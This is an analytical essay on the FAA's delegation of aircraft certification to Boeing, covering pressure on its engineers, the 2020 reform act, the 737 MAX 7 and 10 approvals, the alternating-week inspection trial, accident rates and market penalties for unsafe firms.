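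"Perceived" and "potential" together could cover anything from a threat to a remark that an engineer found pushy. But four-fifths of those who reported pressure had experienced it in more than one situation. Respondents attributed it to heavy workloads and tight schedules, among other causes.

More than 520 people answered the survey. The committee gives no response rate, but if Boeing surveyed all of the unit's roughly 1,500 members, about a third replied. The 39 percent who reported pressure would then be about 200 people, and the share of the whole unit that felt pressure could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the non-respondents felt it, to 79 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 39 percent could be too high or too low, because people with a complaint may be more willing than others to answer a survey, or more afraid to.

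Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in October 2019 that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That is compatible with the other figures, because an engineer can know the procedure and still not trust it. Two former heads of the MAX programme told committee staff that they had known about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

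Boeing repeated the survey in 2019, and in 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to run it. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) gives the later results.

| Survey | Run by | Replies | Perceived pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
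| 2022 | Integrity Lab | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The large reported fall after 2019 is hard to interpret because Integrity Lab wrote new questions with the FAA's help, people may answer an outsider differently, and Boeing did not publish the full results. A 2022 question gives better evidence of improvement because it does not depend on comparing surveys. 49.4 percent of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and only 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse. Fear of retaliation fell more slowly, and by 2022 more people feared retaliation than had encountered any interference.

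### A duty to the agency and a salary from Boeing

When the FAA still chose its own designees at Boeing, each had a regular contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. ODA members usually reach the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers, an arrangement the FAA wanted partly to reduce the number of enquiries its experts received. A member therefore has less direct contact with the FAA specialists who most need to hear her doubts than with the Boeing managers who can damage her career.

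Unit members can feel this kind of pressure without being threatened. For example, a unit member might have doubts about a safety analysis a week before a flight test. If she refuses to sign, the programme misses a deadline now and everyone knows why, whereas the harm from signing wrongly would probably come years later and many other people would share the blame. She may also have helped to design the system as one of Boeing's technical experts, a dual role that respondents in 2016 named as a source of pressure.

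The FAA had evidence of divided loyalty before the MAX flew. In enforcement cases that it settled with Boeing in 2015, it found that unit staff who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company. Under the settlement, the people in the unit's top two posts "will not advocate" for Boeing. After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of pressure on unit members at its 787 factory in South Carolina, Aviation Week reports. Settlements leave allegations unproven, but these are harder to dismiss than a survey percentage because they concerned specific people at a specific plant.

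By 2022 Boeing had grouped the unit members with the most certification work under supervisors who had regulatory experience. An expert panel required by Congress reviewed the new structure and reported in February 2024. In passages that The Air Current quotes, the panel said the restructuring had "decreased opportunities for interference and retaliation", but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and "furlough ranking", the order in which a company lays people off. Unit members told the panel about "unintended consequences" of raising concerns. The panel also criticised slow or missing feedback to employees who reported safety problems, and thought this could undermine Boeing's safety management system.

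Retaliation through salaries and layoffs is hard to police. A manager who ranks an engineer low for raising concerns can give other reasons, and the engineer has no way to show what her ranking would otherwise have been. A legal ban on retaliation helps only when somebody can prove the motive.

Pressure does not explain every failure to report, though. The House committee listed four occasions when unit members did not tell the FAA about problems with the MAX, including the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS in the simulator. In several of these cases no rule required them to tell the agency, and the committee thought they had taken too narrow a view of their duties. One unit member complained in a February 2016 email of having "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". These unit members seem to have needed a clear duty to report their doubts, and someone at the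 FAA to report them to, more than protection from their managers.

### A warning from the factory

Ed Pierson, the best-known witness on pressure at Boeing, worked outside the ODA unit as a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, as Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Pierson warned that exhausted employees were bypassing procedures, either deliberately or without realising it, and recommended temporarily stopping the line. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule.

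Pierson and Campbell met more than five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing did not slow production, and Pierson took early retirement that August. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Muilenburg and then to the whole board.

Boeing says that executives reviewed Pierson's concerns in detail both times, and that he gave no specific information about any defect. Press reports support his general account. The *Seattle Times* reported that by early September 2018 the plant was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. But the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so he should not get credit for predicting the crashes.

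He also said little about retaliation in his testimony. He could reach the head of the programme, and he left by choice. He had difficulty getting anyone, including the government, to act. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with him, and only did so after members of Congress had publicly put pressure on the agency's head.

### Pressure inside the FAA

FAA engineers do not depend on Boeing for their pay, so if delegation were the whole problem, they should feel much freer than engineers who do. In late 2019 the agency's aviation safety leaders asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to study their staff's safety culture. MITRE sent a survey to all 7,147 staff, and 1,814 replied. It also interviewed 17 executives and union leaders and held focus groups with 93 employees and managers in six cities. The FAA released the draft report in August 2020, and it appears in the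 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*.

Forty-nine percent of respondents disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure, and only 39 percent thought that industry had an appropriate level of influence. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 percent believed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and 54 percent thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately.

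The staff mostly trusted their immediate managers. Across the whole organisation, 77 percent felt that their manager listened when they raised a safety issue, and 69 percent were comfortable reporting one. They had less faith in senior managers. Certification staff split 41 percent to 41 percent on whether those managers led by example on safety.

Focus group participants said that when an FAA engineer stood in a company's way, the company would complain to senior officials or to Congress. One participant said industry people "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Staff rarely expected formal punishment, but many thought that someone who raised safety issues too often might lose a promotion or get an unwelcome assignment. Participants also complained about companies besides Boeing. One said FAA executives took every call from Gulfstream, which makes business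 jets.

Some managers, however, told MITRE that certain employees followed the regulations too literally and did not understand how their superiors had reached a decision. When a manager overrules a specialist, the specialist may see industry pressure where the manager sees an ordinary difference of judgement, and a survey of opinions cannot show who is right.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, called the survey results "damning" and wrote of officials "rolling over for industry" in the committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on Results of 2019 FAA Employee Survey* (2020). Focus Malaysia's *FAA employees survey* quotes the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, as finding it "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted the agency took their safety concerns seriously. He promised a confidential reporting programme.

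DeFazio should have treated these numbers more cautiously. MITRE's margin of error, about two percentage points, allows only for chance and assumes that the quarter of employees who replied resembled the rest. Angry employees may have been more likely to reply, and frightened ones less likely. Focus group participants told MITRE that some colleagues had stayed away because they were afraid to speak. About 70 percent of the people surveyed worked in Flight Standards, which deals mainly with airlines, pilots and mechanics, so the agency-wide figures are a poor guide to relations with Boeing.

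MITRE also conducted the survey while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was being criticized, which may have lowered respondents' opinions of the leadership. MITRE offered the survey as a baseline for later ones, so it cannot show whether opinions had worsened. Congress has since required the FAA to repeat the survey every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*.

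The 56 percent at the FAA and the 39 percent at Boeing don't show that government engineers are under more pressure than company ones, because the two surveys asked questions that were too different. Boeing asked its staff about their own experience, while MITRE asked for opinions about the agency, and one notorious case can lower the opinion of many people who never experienced anything similar.

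### From pressure to a changed decision

In two cases, FAA managers overruled their specialists after Boeing objected. The first concerned the MAX's rudder cables. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree to a paper that let Boeing try to show compliance without changing the design. A review panel supported them in January 2017, finding that the FAA did not have enough information to judge compliance and that two design changes were practical. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later, and in June its managers upheld the paper.

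The second case concerned lightning protection for the 787's fuel tanks. Boeing had removed copper foil from part of the wing and reportedly built about 40 aircraft that way before the FAA approved the change. The agency's Boeing office formally rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA management accepted its position on 1 March.

In both cases the decision changed, which no survey could establish. But when DeFazio and a colleague wrote to the FAA about the cases, they acknowledged that the managers might have had reasonable explanations. Both cases reached Congress because somebody was unhappy with the outcome, and nobody has published a count of the times Boeing objected and FAA managers backed their engineers.

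Moving a decision from the company to the government therefore does not remove the pressure, but makes it easier to see. The FAA's papers on contested issues have a grid where its specialists record whether they agree, so Congress could learn that six of them had refused. Boeing unit members' doubts about MCAS were in internal emails, which Congress obtained only after two crashes.

No one knows how often pressure on unit members changes a safety finding. An engineer may resist it, or may give way on a point where the manager happened to be right. If the 200 or so people who reported pressure in 2016 each met it twice a year and wrongly gave way one time in fifty, Boeing's unit would make eight bad findings a year. At one time in a thousand, it would make two in five years. The survey results would be the same at either rate. To tell the two apart, government inspectors would have to check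 the same work as the company's inspectors and compare the findings.

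## Boeing's approval powers withdrawn and restored, 2019 to 2026

From September 2025 to July 2026, FAA inspectors and Boeing's own authorised staff alternated weeks giving new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft their final approval. The FAA reported that both groups had similar findings, and gave the job back to Boeing. This episode is the closest thing in Boeing's recent history to a direct comparison of government and company inspection. By then Congress had also changed the law on delegation, and the FAA had been reviewing two more versions of the MAX under stricter rules.

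### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, about a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains the act's provisions, several of which address specific failures in the approval of the MAX.

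The first, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, requires an airliner manufacturer to give the FAA the design details, purpose and possible failures of any system, such as MCAS, that changes the flight path without a command from the pilots. The manufacturer must also submit the system's safety assessment and report any later change in the design or analysis that would materially alter what it has submitted. Boeing would probably have broken this rule by withholding the assessment with the ten-second threshold. The pilots' manual must describe these systems too, so FAA officials could no longer agree to leave one out.

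The manufacturer must disclose a system like MCAS because of what the system does, even if the company thinks it is harmless. The manufacturer must also disclose any failure that it "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic, but a company that honestly underestimates a danger, as Boeing seems to have done with the 787 battery, can comply and still leave the FAA misinformed.

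The Act also limits delegation. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* bars the FAA from delegating safety findings about a critical design feature until it has validated the assumptions about how people will respond. A feature is critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check the four-second reaction time assumed for MCAS before passing the system to Boeing's unit. But the agency can skip this step for a "routine task", and Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of a familiar system.

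Congress repealed part of the 2018 law at the same time. The old wording, which is still in the notes to the U.S. Code, required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation later showed a need for limits. The agency then had to help the company regain any function it had lost. This wording supports AirInsight's account of the law over Brookings' milder one, although the FAA could still cancel a delegation for any reason.

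Companies still nominate the members of their ODA units, but under the U.S. Code the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject each nominee. The FAA may withdraw its approval later, and it may not delegate the decision to the company. It must also assign its own specialists to advise unit members at large manufacturers, and nobody may stop members from contacting the agency. This should help engineers who previously had little direct contact with the FAA's experts.

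The protection against pressure is weaker. The Act forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's official work, but the U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or as the presence of conflicting duties. The salary and layoff decisions that worried the expert panel may count as neither. A member who experiences interference must report it to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA. A supervisor who interferes faces a fine under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, which sets the general maximum for an individual at $1,100 before inflation adjustments.

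Companies face larger fines, of up to $1 million each time they knowingly fail to disclose safety-critical information or present for approval an aircraft they know does not match its design. But the simulator-training discount Boeing had promised Southwest was also $1 million per aircraft, so on an order of many aircraft it would have cost Boeing far more than the maximum fine for one violation. The Act addresses this problem more directly by banning financial incentives tied to how much pilot training an aircraft needs. The FAA can also refuse the certificate, as before, which would hurt a manufacturer far more than the fine.

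Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain FAA engineers, inspectors and other experts. This would pay for 150 of the 10,000 people Elwell thought the FAA would need to replace delegation, at the cost per employee implied by his 2019 estimate. Congress was therefore funding better supervision of company engineers, not their replacement. It also banned the FAA from giving staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

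### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

Two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still awaiting approval when the Act passed. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after "almost a decade of extensive review". The MAX 10 followed in October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026) puts the wait for the MAX 10 at five years. The FAA says an amended certificate normally takes three to five years, and the original MAX took just over five.

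The FAA did more of the work itself this time. On the MAX 7, it performed or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, the subjects on which it had known too little about MCAS. It also required a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, because the system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. Boeing asked in 2023 for an exemption to deliver the MAX 7 before fixing this problem, but withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door-plug accident. The FAA did not say in its announcement who discovered the overheating, so the redesign is not evidence that either government or company engineers are better at finding faults.

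Boeing needed a second exemption, this time from Congress. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system ranked warnings by urgency and helped pilots decide what to do first. Neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 was going to meet the deadline. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for approval before the Act became law.

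In return, Congress required safety upgrades across the whole MAX fleet. One year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, no new MAX may receive an airworthiness certificate without them, and after three years no MAX may fly without them. PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* (2025) summarises the FAA's notice of the upgrades, which include an improved angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to turn off certain warnings. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, so airlines have until about October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to upgrade their existing aircraft.

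The aircraft still needed testing and engineering work during the long delays. Boeing received permission to begin the second phase of the MAX 10's certification flights only in December 2025, according to Air Data News' *FAA clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 to begin next phase*, and the enthusiast site Avgeekery listed the anti-ice and alerting systems as unfinished at about that time. A person who thinks regulators are too cautious could still point to the delays, especially since customers had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s by the time of its approval, a Boeing figure reported in Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. It is too early to tell whether the longer review made either aircraft safer, and the first MAX 10 is not due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet until 2027.

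### Who gave each aircraft its final approval

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, instead gives the 2024 door-plug accident as the reason. But the FAA was already doing the final check on the MAX before that accident, and had itself passed the aircraft involved, which was missing bolts.

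| Period | Issued MAX certificates | Issued 787 certificates | Monthly limit on MAX production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 withdrawal | Boeing | Boeing | None |
| 2019 to 2022 | FAA | Boeing | None |
| 2022 to January 2024 | FAA | FAA | None |
| January 2024 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA | 38 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Alternating weeks | Alternating weeks | 38, rising to 47 |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing | 47 |

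The FAA imposed the production limit after the door-plug accident. It first raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*), to 42 a month, according to Avgeekery. The limit was 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing had been building up to 52 a month in 2018.

A production limit is easier to use than ending Boeing's delegated authority, because the agency doesn't have to take over any work. It also costs the manufacturer money immediately. But slower production did not remove the pressure on workers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) includes a Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff from May 2024, when the limit was 38 aircraft a month. Only 47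 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

The FAA issued every MAX certificate for about six years without hiring 10,000 people, so an agency can take back one task even if it could not take back all of them. It is less clear that taking back this task achieved much. After the door-plug accident, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing MAX production at Boeing and its main supplier, and alleged 97 violations by Boeing. They found 23 examples of workers not following procedures or lacking the necessary skill. The FAA had by then controlled the final step, issuing certificates, for more than four years, but serious problems had continued in the earlier steps.

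The audit may have found so much partly because Boeing had only 48 hours' notice. The FAA usually gives one or two weeks, which it says is often needed to make sure the right people and materials are available.

### What the alternating weeks could show

The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing some certificates on 29 September 2025, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would issue all of them from the following Monday, explaining that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both Boeing and the agency.

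In that announcement, the FAA did not disclose how many aircraft each side had inspected, how many defects each found, how serious the defects were, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable. It had not set a threshold in its 2025 announcement either, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have led it to keep the approval work.

Comparing the faults reported in alternating weeks is still a better method than comparing accidents. Both groups inspected aircraft of the same designs, built by the same workers in the same factories, so neither should have received a much worse batch. If Boeing's inspectors had been ignoring common faults, they would have reported noticeably fewer than the FAA's.

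Rare faults are a different matter. If Boeing built 40 MAXs a month, each side would have inspected about 160 of them in eight months. Suppose that one aircraft in 100 reaches the final check with a dangerous defect, and that FAA inspectors catch 90 percent of these defects while Boeing's catch only 45 percent. On average the FAA would find

160 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 1.44

dangerous defects, and Boeing would find 0.72. With numbers this small, chance matters more than skill, and Boeing's inspectors would find at least as many as the FAA's about 46 percent of the time. The trial could easily have missed the fact that one group was twice as good as the other at the part of the job that matters most.

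Even a much longer trial would have had a blind spot, because each aircraft had only one final inspection. If both groups overlooked the same kind of defect, their findings would match perfectly. The FAA could have learned more by having both groups inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's notes. Suppose each group found 40 defects, and 32 of them were the same. Boeing's inspectors would have found 32 of the FAA's 40, or 80 percent, which suggests that they find about 80 percent of all defects. The total would then be

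40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

Together, the two groups would have found 48 defects, leaving about two that neither group found. This method assumes that a defect one group misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Some defects, like the door plug's missing bolts, are hard for anyone to find, so the true number missed by both groups would probably be higher.

Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and that the company would get its powers back if they did well. This gave their managers a strong reason not to interfere with them, which will be weaker now that the comparison is over. Since Boeing knew the schedule, it could in principle have chosen which aircraft to present in which week. Nothing suggests that it did, but the FAA could have ruled this out by assigning aircraft at random.

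The comparison also covered only the last stage of production. Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft and does not let Boeing certify the designs of the MAX or 787 again. A final inspection could not have caught the flaw in MCAS because the flaw was part of the approved design. The alternating weeks therefore do not show whether company engineers can judge their employer's designs, which was the main question after the two crashes.

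### Success for delegation or a slide back

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, presents the return of Boeing's approval powers as a better use of inspectors, who he says can do more good by "identifying and addressing potential risks earlier in the manufacturing process" than by signing certificates at the end. When the agency began sharing the work with Boeing in 2025, it promised that more inspectors would watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report safety problems without fear. The trade site AirInsight also viewed the decision favourably and stressed that FAA oversight would continue.

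When the FAA approved the MAX 7, the Aerospace Industries Association called the American system "the benchmark for the world". The association represents manufacturers, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the FAA's closer involvement in the MAX 7 is evidence that an agency can regain control over important design questions without ending delegation.

The opposite view is that the FAA is returning to the arrangement that failed. Werner (2026) implies this in the headline of *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, which ended with the word "Again." The headline exaggerates what Boeing regained, and Werner's summary also says the company has earned back the FAA's trust.

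In 2019 Michael Stumo, whose daughter Samya died in the Ethiopian crash, called on the FAA to revoke Boeing's ODA altogether. In a statement published in Clifford Law Offices' *Max8 Crash Families Send Demand Letter to FAA and DOT Chiefs*, he argued that the conflict between profit and safety "cannot be reconciled". Congress passed the 2020 Act after he spoke, but the conflict he described still exists. Eight months of good results under observation cannot show how Boeing's inspectors will behave when the company is behind schedule and nobody is comparing them with the government's.

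Bedford's argument about the final check is convincing, because the FAA's inspectors missed the door plug and its factory audit found far more. But the argument depends on inspectors finding problems for themselves once they are in the factory. Broderick's *Amid Surveillance Push, FAA Still Largely Reliant On Boeing’s Data* describes a MAX that flew with a rag left in an engine cowling. Boeing reported the incident voluntarily and blamed a mechanic's choice of tool tray, but FAA inspector Johnathan Arnold was not satisfied with that explanation. The FAA might never have known about the rag without Boeing's report, and it might have accepted Boeing's explanation if an inspector like Arnold had not doubted it.

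The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025, before the alternating weeks began, so the agency must decide by mid-2028 whether to renew it again. By then Boeing will have been issuing all the certificates for nearly two years. If the FAA reinspects a random sample of those aircraft and publishes the results, they could show whether Boeing's inspectors stayed as careful after the comparison ended.

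## Accident rates, share prices and penalties

Defects too rare to show up in eight months of inspections should eventually show up in crashes, so defenders of delegation often point to the accident record, which at first glance supports them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes air safety, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million.

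Part of this improvement came while the FAA was delegating more, notably after it created the ODA programme in 2005. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the worldwide fatal accident rate for jets was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. That fall would be hard to explain if company engineers had been approving many dangerous designs.

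A few dangerous designs would be easy to miss in the accident rate, though. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in the last decade, including the two MAX crashes. If design flaws like MCAS had caused four crashes instead of two, the total would have been 33, and the rate would still have fallen by 57 percent. Most accidents have little to do with how a regulator approved the aircraft. The most common kind is the runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, often because of weather or a bad landing.

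Many other changes over the same period would have made flying safer whoever made the compliance findings. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the improvement to technology that arrived with each new generation of aircraft. Engines fail less often, pilots train in realistic simulators, and investigators publish what they learn from each crash. Many airlines also let pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes without punishment. The accident rate fell most steeply in the 1960s, long before the ODA programme.

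In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance at commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger fatality rate more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because they had fewer accidents of the kinds the new rules addressed. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of economic research on airline safety, treats this as suggestive evidence that the rules worked. But the large airlines, which the new rules did not cover, offer a comparison group, and their total accident rate fell by 54 percent over the same years. Total accident rates and passenger fatality rates are not quite comparable, but much of the commuters' improvement might have happened without the rules.

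Congress stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978 but left safety rules in place. Airlines then faced much more competition, and accident rates kept falling about as fast as before. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that competition makes firms cut corners, at least where a regulator still enforces safety standards.

### How unsafe was the early MAX?

Fatal accidents are now so rare that comparisons over a year or two mean little. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, as counting 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, a 60 percent fall in the rate. IATA counted 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. The two bodies presumably include different kinds of flight, and with totals this small, the difference can affect whether safety appears to have improved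 or worsened. Boeing's 2025 figures leave out the Air India 787 crash that June because an international review group had not yet settled on its cause.

The MAX's early record was bad enough to stand out even so. Airlines began flying it in May 2017, and fewer than 400 were in service when regulators grounded it in March 2019. If Boeing delivered them at a steady pace, the average aircraft had been flying for about 11 months, or 335 days. At four flights a day, the fleet made roughly

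400 × 335 × 4 ≈ 540,000 flights.

The MAX had two crashes in about 540,000 flights, or about 3.7 per million. The average for all commercial flights in 2018 was 0.36 per million, according to industry data cited in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021). The MAX therefore crashed about ten times as often as the average airliner. The number of flights is an estimate and could be off by a third, but the MAX's crash rate would still be several times the average.

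An aircraft with average safety would have had

0.54 × 0.36 ≈ 0.19

fatal crashes in that many flights. It would have had about an 18 percent chance of at least one crash, and about one chance in 60 of two or more. So the Lion Air crash alone was weak statistical evidence against the MAX. Two crashes were much stronger evidence, but with dozens of airliner types in service, one of them might occasionally have such a run by bad luck. What ruled out bad luck was that investigators found the same software pushing the nose down both times.

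Boeing's figures for whole aircraft families cover far more flights. They count fatal hull losses, meaning accidents that killed someone and destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

| Aircraft | In service from | Fatal hull losses to 2025 | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | 51 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | 21 | 0.27 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | 11 | 0.08 |
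| Boeing 737 MAX | 2017 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, older engines | 1988 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 2016 | 1 | 0.04 |

Each version of the 737 was much safer than its predecessor until the MAX. The MAX's rate has fallen from about 3.7 fatal hull losses per million flights to 0.27 because it has since made nearly seven million flights without another. The current rate is lower than the average of 0.52 for all jets since 1959, but that average includes the accidents of the early jet age.

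### The comparison with Europe

European approval also relies heavily on manufacturers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a company such as Airbus as a design organisation. Within the company, engineers check that work they did not produce complies with the rules. EASA decides which parts of a project to examine based on how novel and complex they are, how bad a failure would be and how well the company has performed before. It generally accepts the company's declaration that the rest complies, but EASA still issues the type certificate.

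Members of Boeing's ODA unit legally represent the government, while their counterparts at Airbus represent Airbus. In that sense, Europe relies on the company more than the United States does, which fits Elwell's claim to Congress that European regulators delegate more. The European system is also more transparent, because it doesn't present company employees as government officials.

The older A320s and the 737s of the same era have almost identical records, at 0.07 and 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures. Each figure covers well over 100 million flights, and many of the same kinds of airline fly both aircraft. Two different ways of delegating produced aircraft of about equal safety, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that delegation by itself causes failures. The A320neo has done better than the MAX, but the two have had only three accidents between them, so the crash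 reports are better evidence of the reasons than the rates are.

However, the comparison cannot show that delegation is harmless, because no large airliner manufacturer works under a regulator that makes all the findings itself. If government engineers would have prevented one crash in ten, both manufacturers would have missed the same improvement, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Do markets punish unsafe firms?

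Economists have tried to measure whether investors and passengers would punish an unsafe manufacturer without a regulator's help. Most use an event study, in which they predict from the overall market's movement how a company's shares would have moved without a crash. They treat the difference between that prediction and the actual movement as investors' estimate of what the crash will cost the company.

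Andrew Chalk's 1986 study of the DC-10 is the best-known attempt to measure how a crash affects a manufacturer's share price. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 percent of its market value, or $100 million, in the four days after the 1979 Chicago crash. Chalk concluded that markets can compel manufacturers to invest in safety even if consumers do not understand the technical details. Rose is sceptical. The shares fell another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the DC-10, and investors may have been worried about government action from the start. Another economist, Gordon Karels, repeated the analysis and found net effects ranging from a 1 percent gain to a 21 percent loss, depending on the dates used, none statistically significant.

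The crashes had little lasting effect on passengers' willingness to fly the DC-10. Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso compared DC-10 traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after the Chicago crash and found no systematic change. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about a third of people booking in the first two weeks avoided the aircraft. By the eighth week, bookings had recovered to within 10 percent of normal.

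*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk 1987) widened the sample to crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's soundness, and estimated the manufacturer's average loss at $21.3 million. Rose reports that there were 19 such crashes and that the effects for Boeing and Lockheed were not significant. The average depended heavily on the 1979 DC-10 crash.

Larger samples exist for airlines. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline lost about 1.3 percent of its market value on the first trading day, or $12 million in 1990 dollars. They found that accidents before 1978 led to almost no loss of passengers. After 13 later accidents, the airline lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, though that estimate is very imprecise.

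Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) asked whether investors distinguish between airlines that are at fault for an accident and those that are not. They divided 56 accidents into 34 that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After pilot errors, shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days, and higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss. When the airline was not at fault, shares fell about half as much, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney took this as a sign that investors punish airlines for fault, but Rose points out that the results for the two groups were not clearly different from each other.

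Later studies also disagree about whether fault affects how share prices respond to a crash. Akyildirim and colleagues found that engine makers' shares fell by 1.64 percent in a day after a crash, whether or not anyone had blamed the engines. But Krieger and Chen (2015) found that aircraft manufacturers' shares recovered when the manufacturer was not at fault and kept falling when it might have been. A penalty imposed regardless of fault is a poor incentive, because a firm cannot avoid it by being careful. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attribute the large movements in airline shares after accidents to short-term trading, which they think gives airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

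These share-price losses look small beside dozens or hundreds of deaths, but they are only part of the penalty, because insurers usually pay for the aircraft and the damages. Share prices may also react little because investors don't care about safety, or because they already expect even a careful firm to have an occasional crash and so learn little from one. Rose concludes that event studies cannot show whether the market punishes carelessness severely or ignores it.

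Rose's own study, published in 1990, avoids this problem by looking at accidents instead of share prices. It followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin was five percentage points higher had about 5 percent fewer accidents the following year, and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. Using the previous year's profits reduces the risk of mistaking low profits that resulted from an accident for its cause. The effect was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed among the largest. The link between low profits and accidents fits the theory that firms with little to lose take more risks, though less profitable airlines may simply lack the money for maintenance. The study gives little reason to think that a company of Boeing's size becomes careless only when profits are low.

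### What investors made of the MAX

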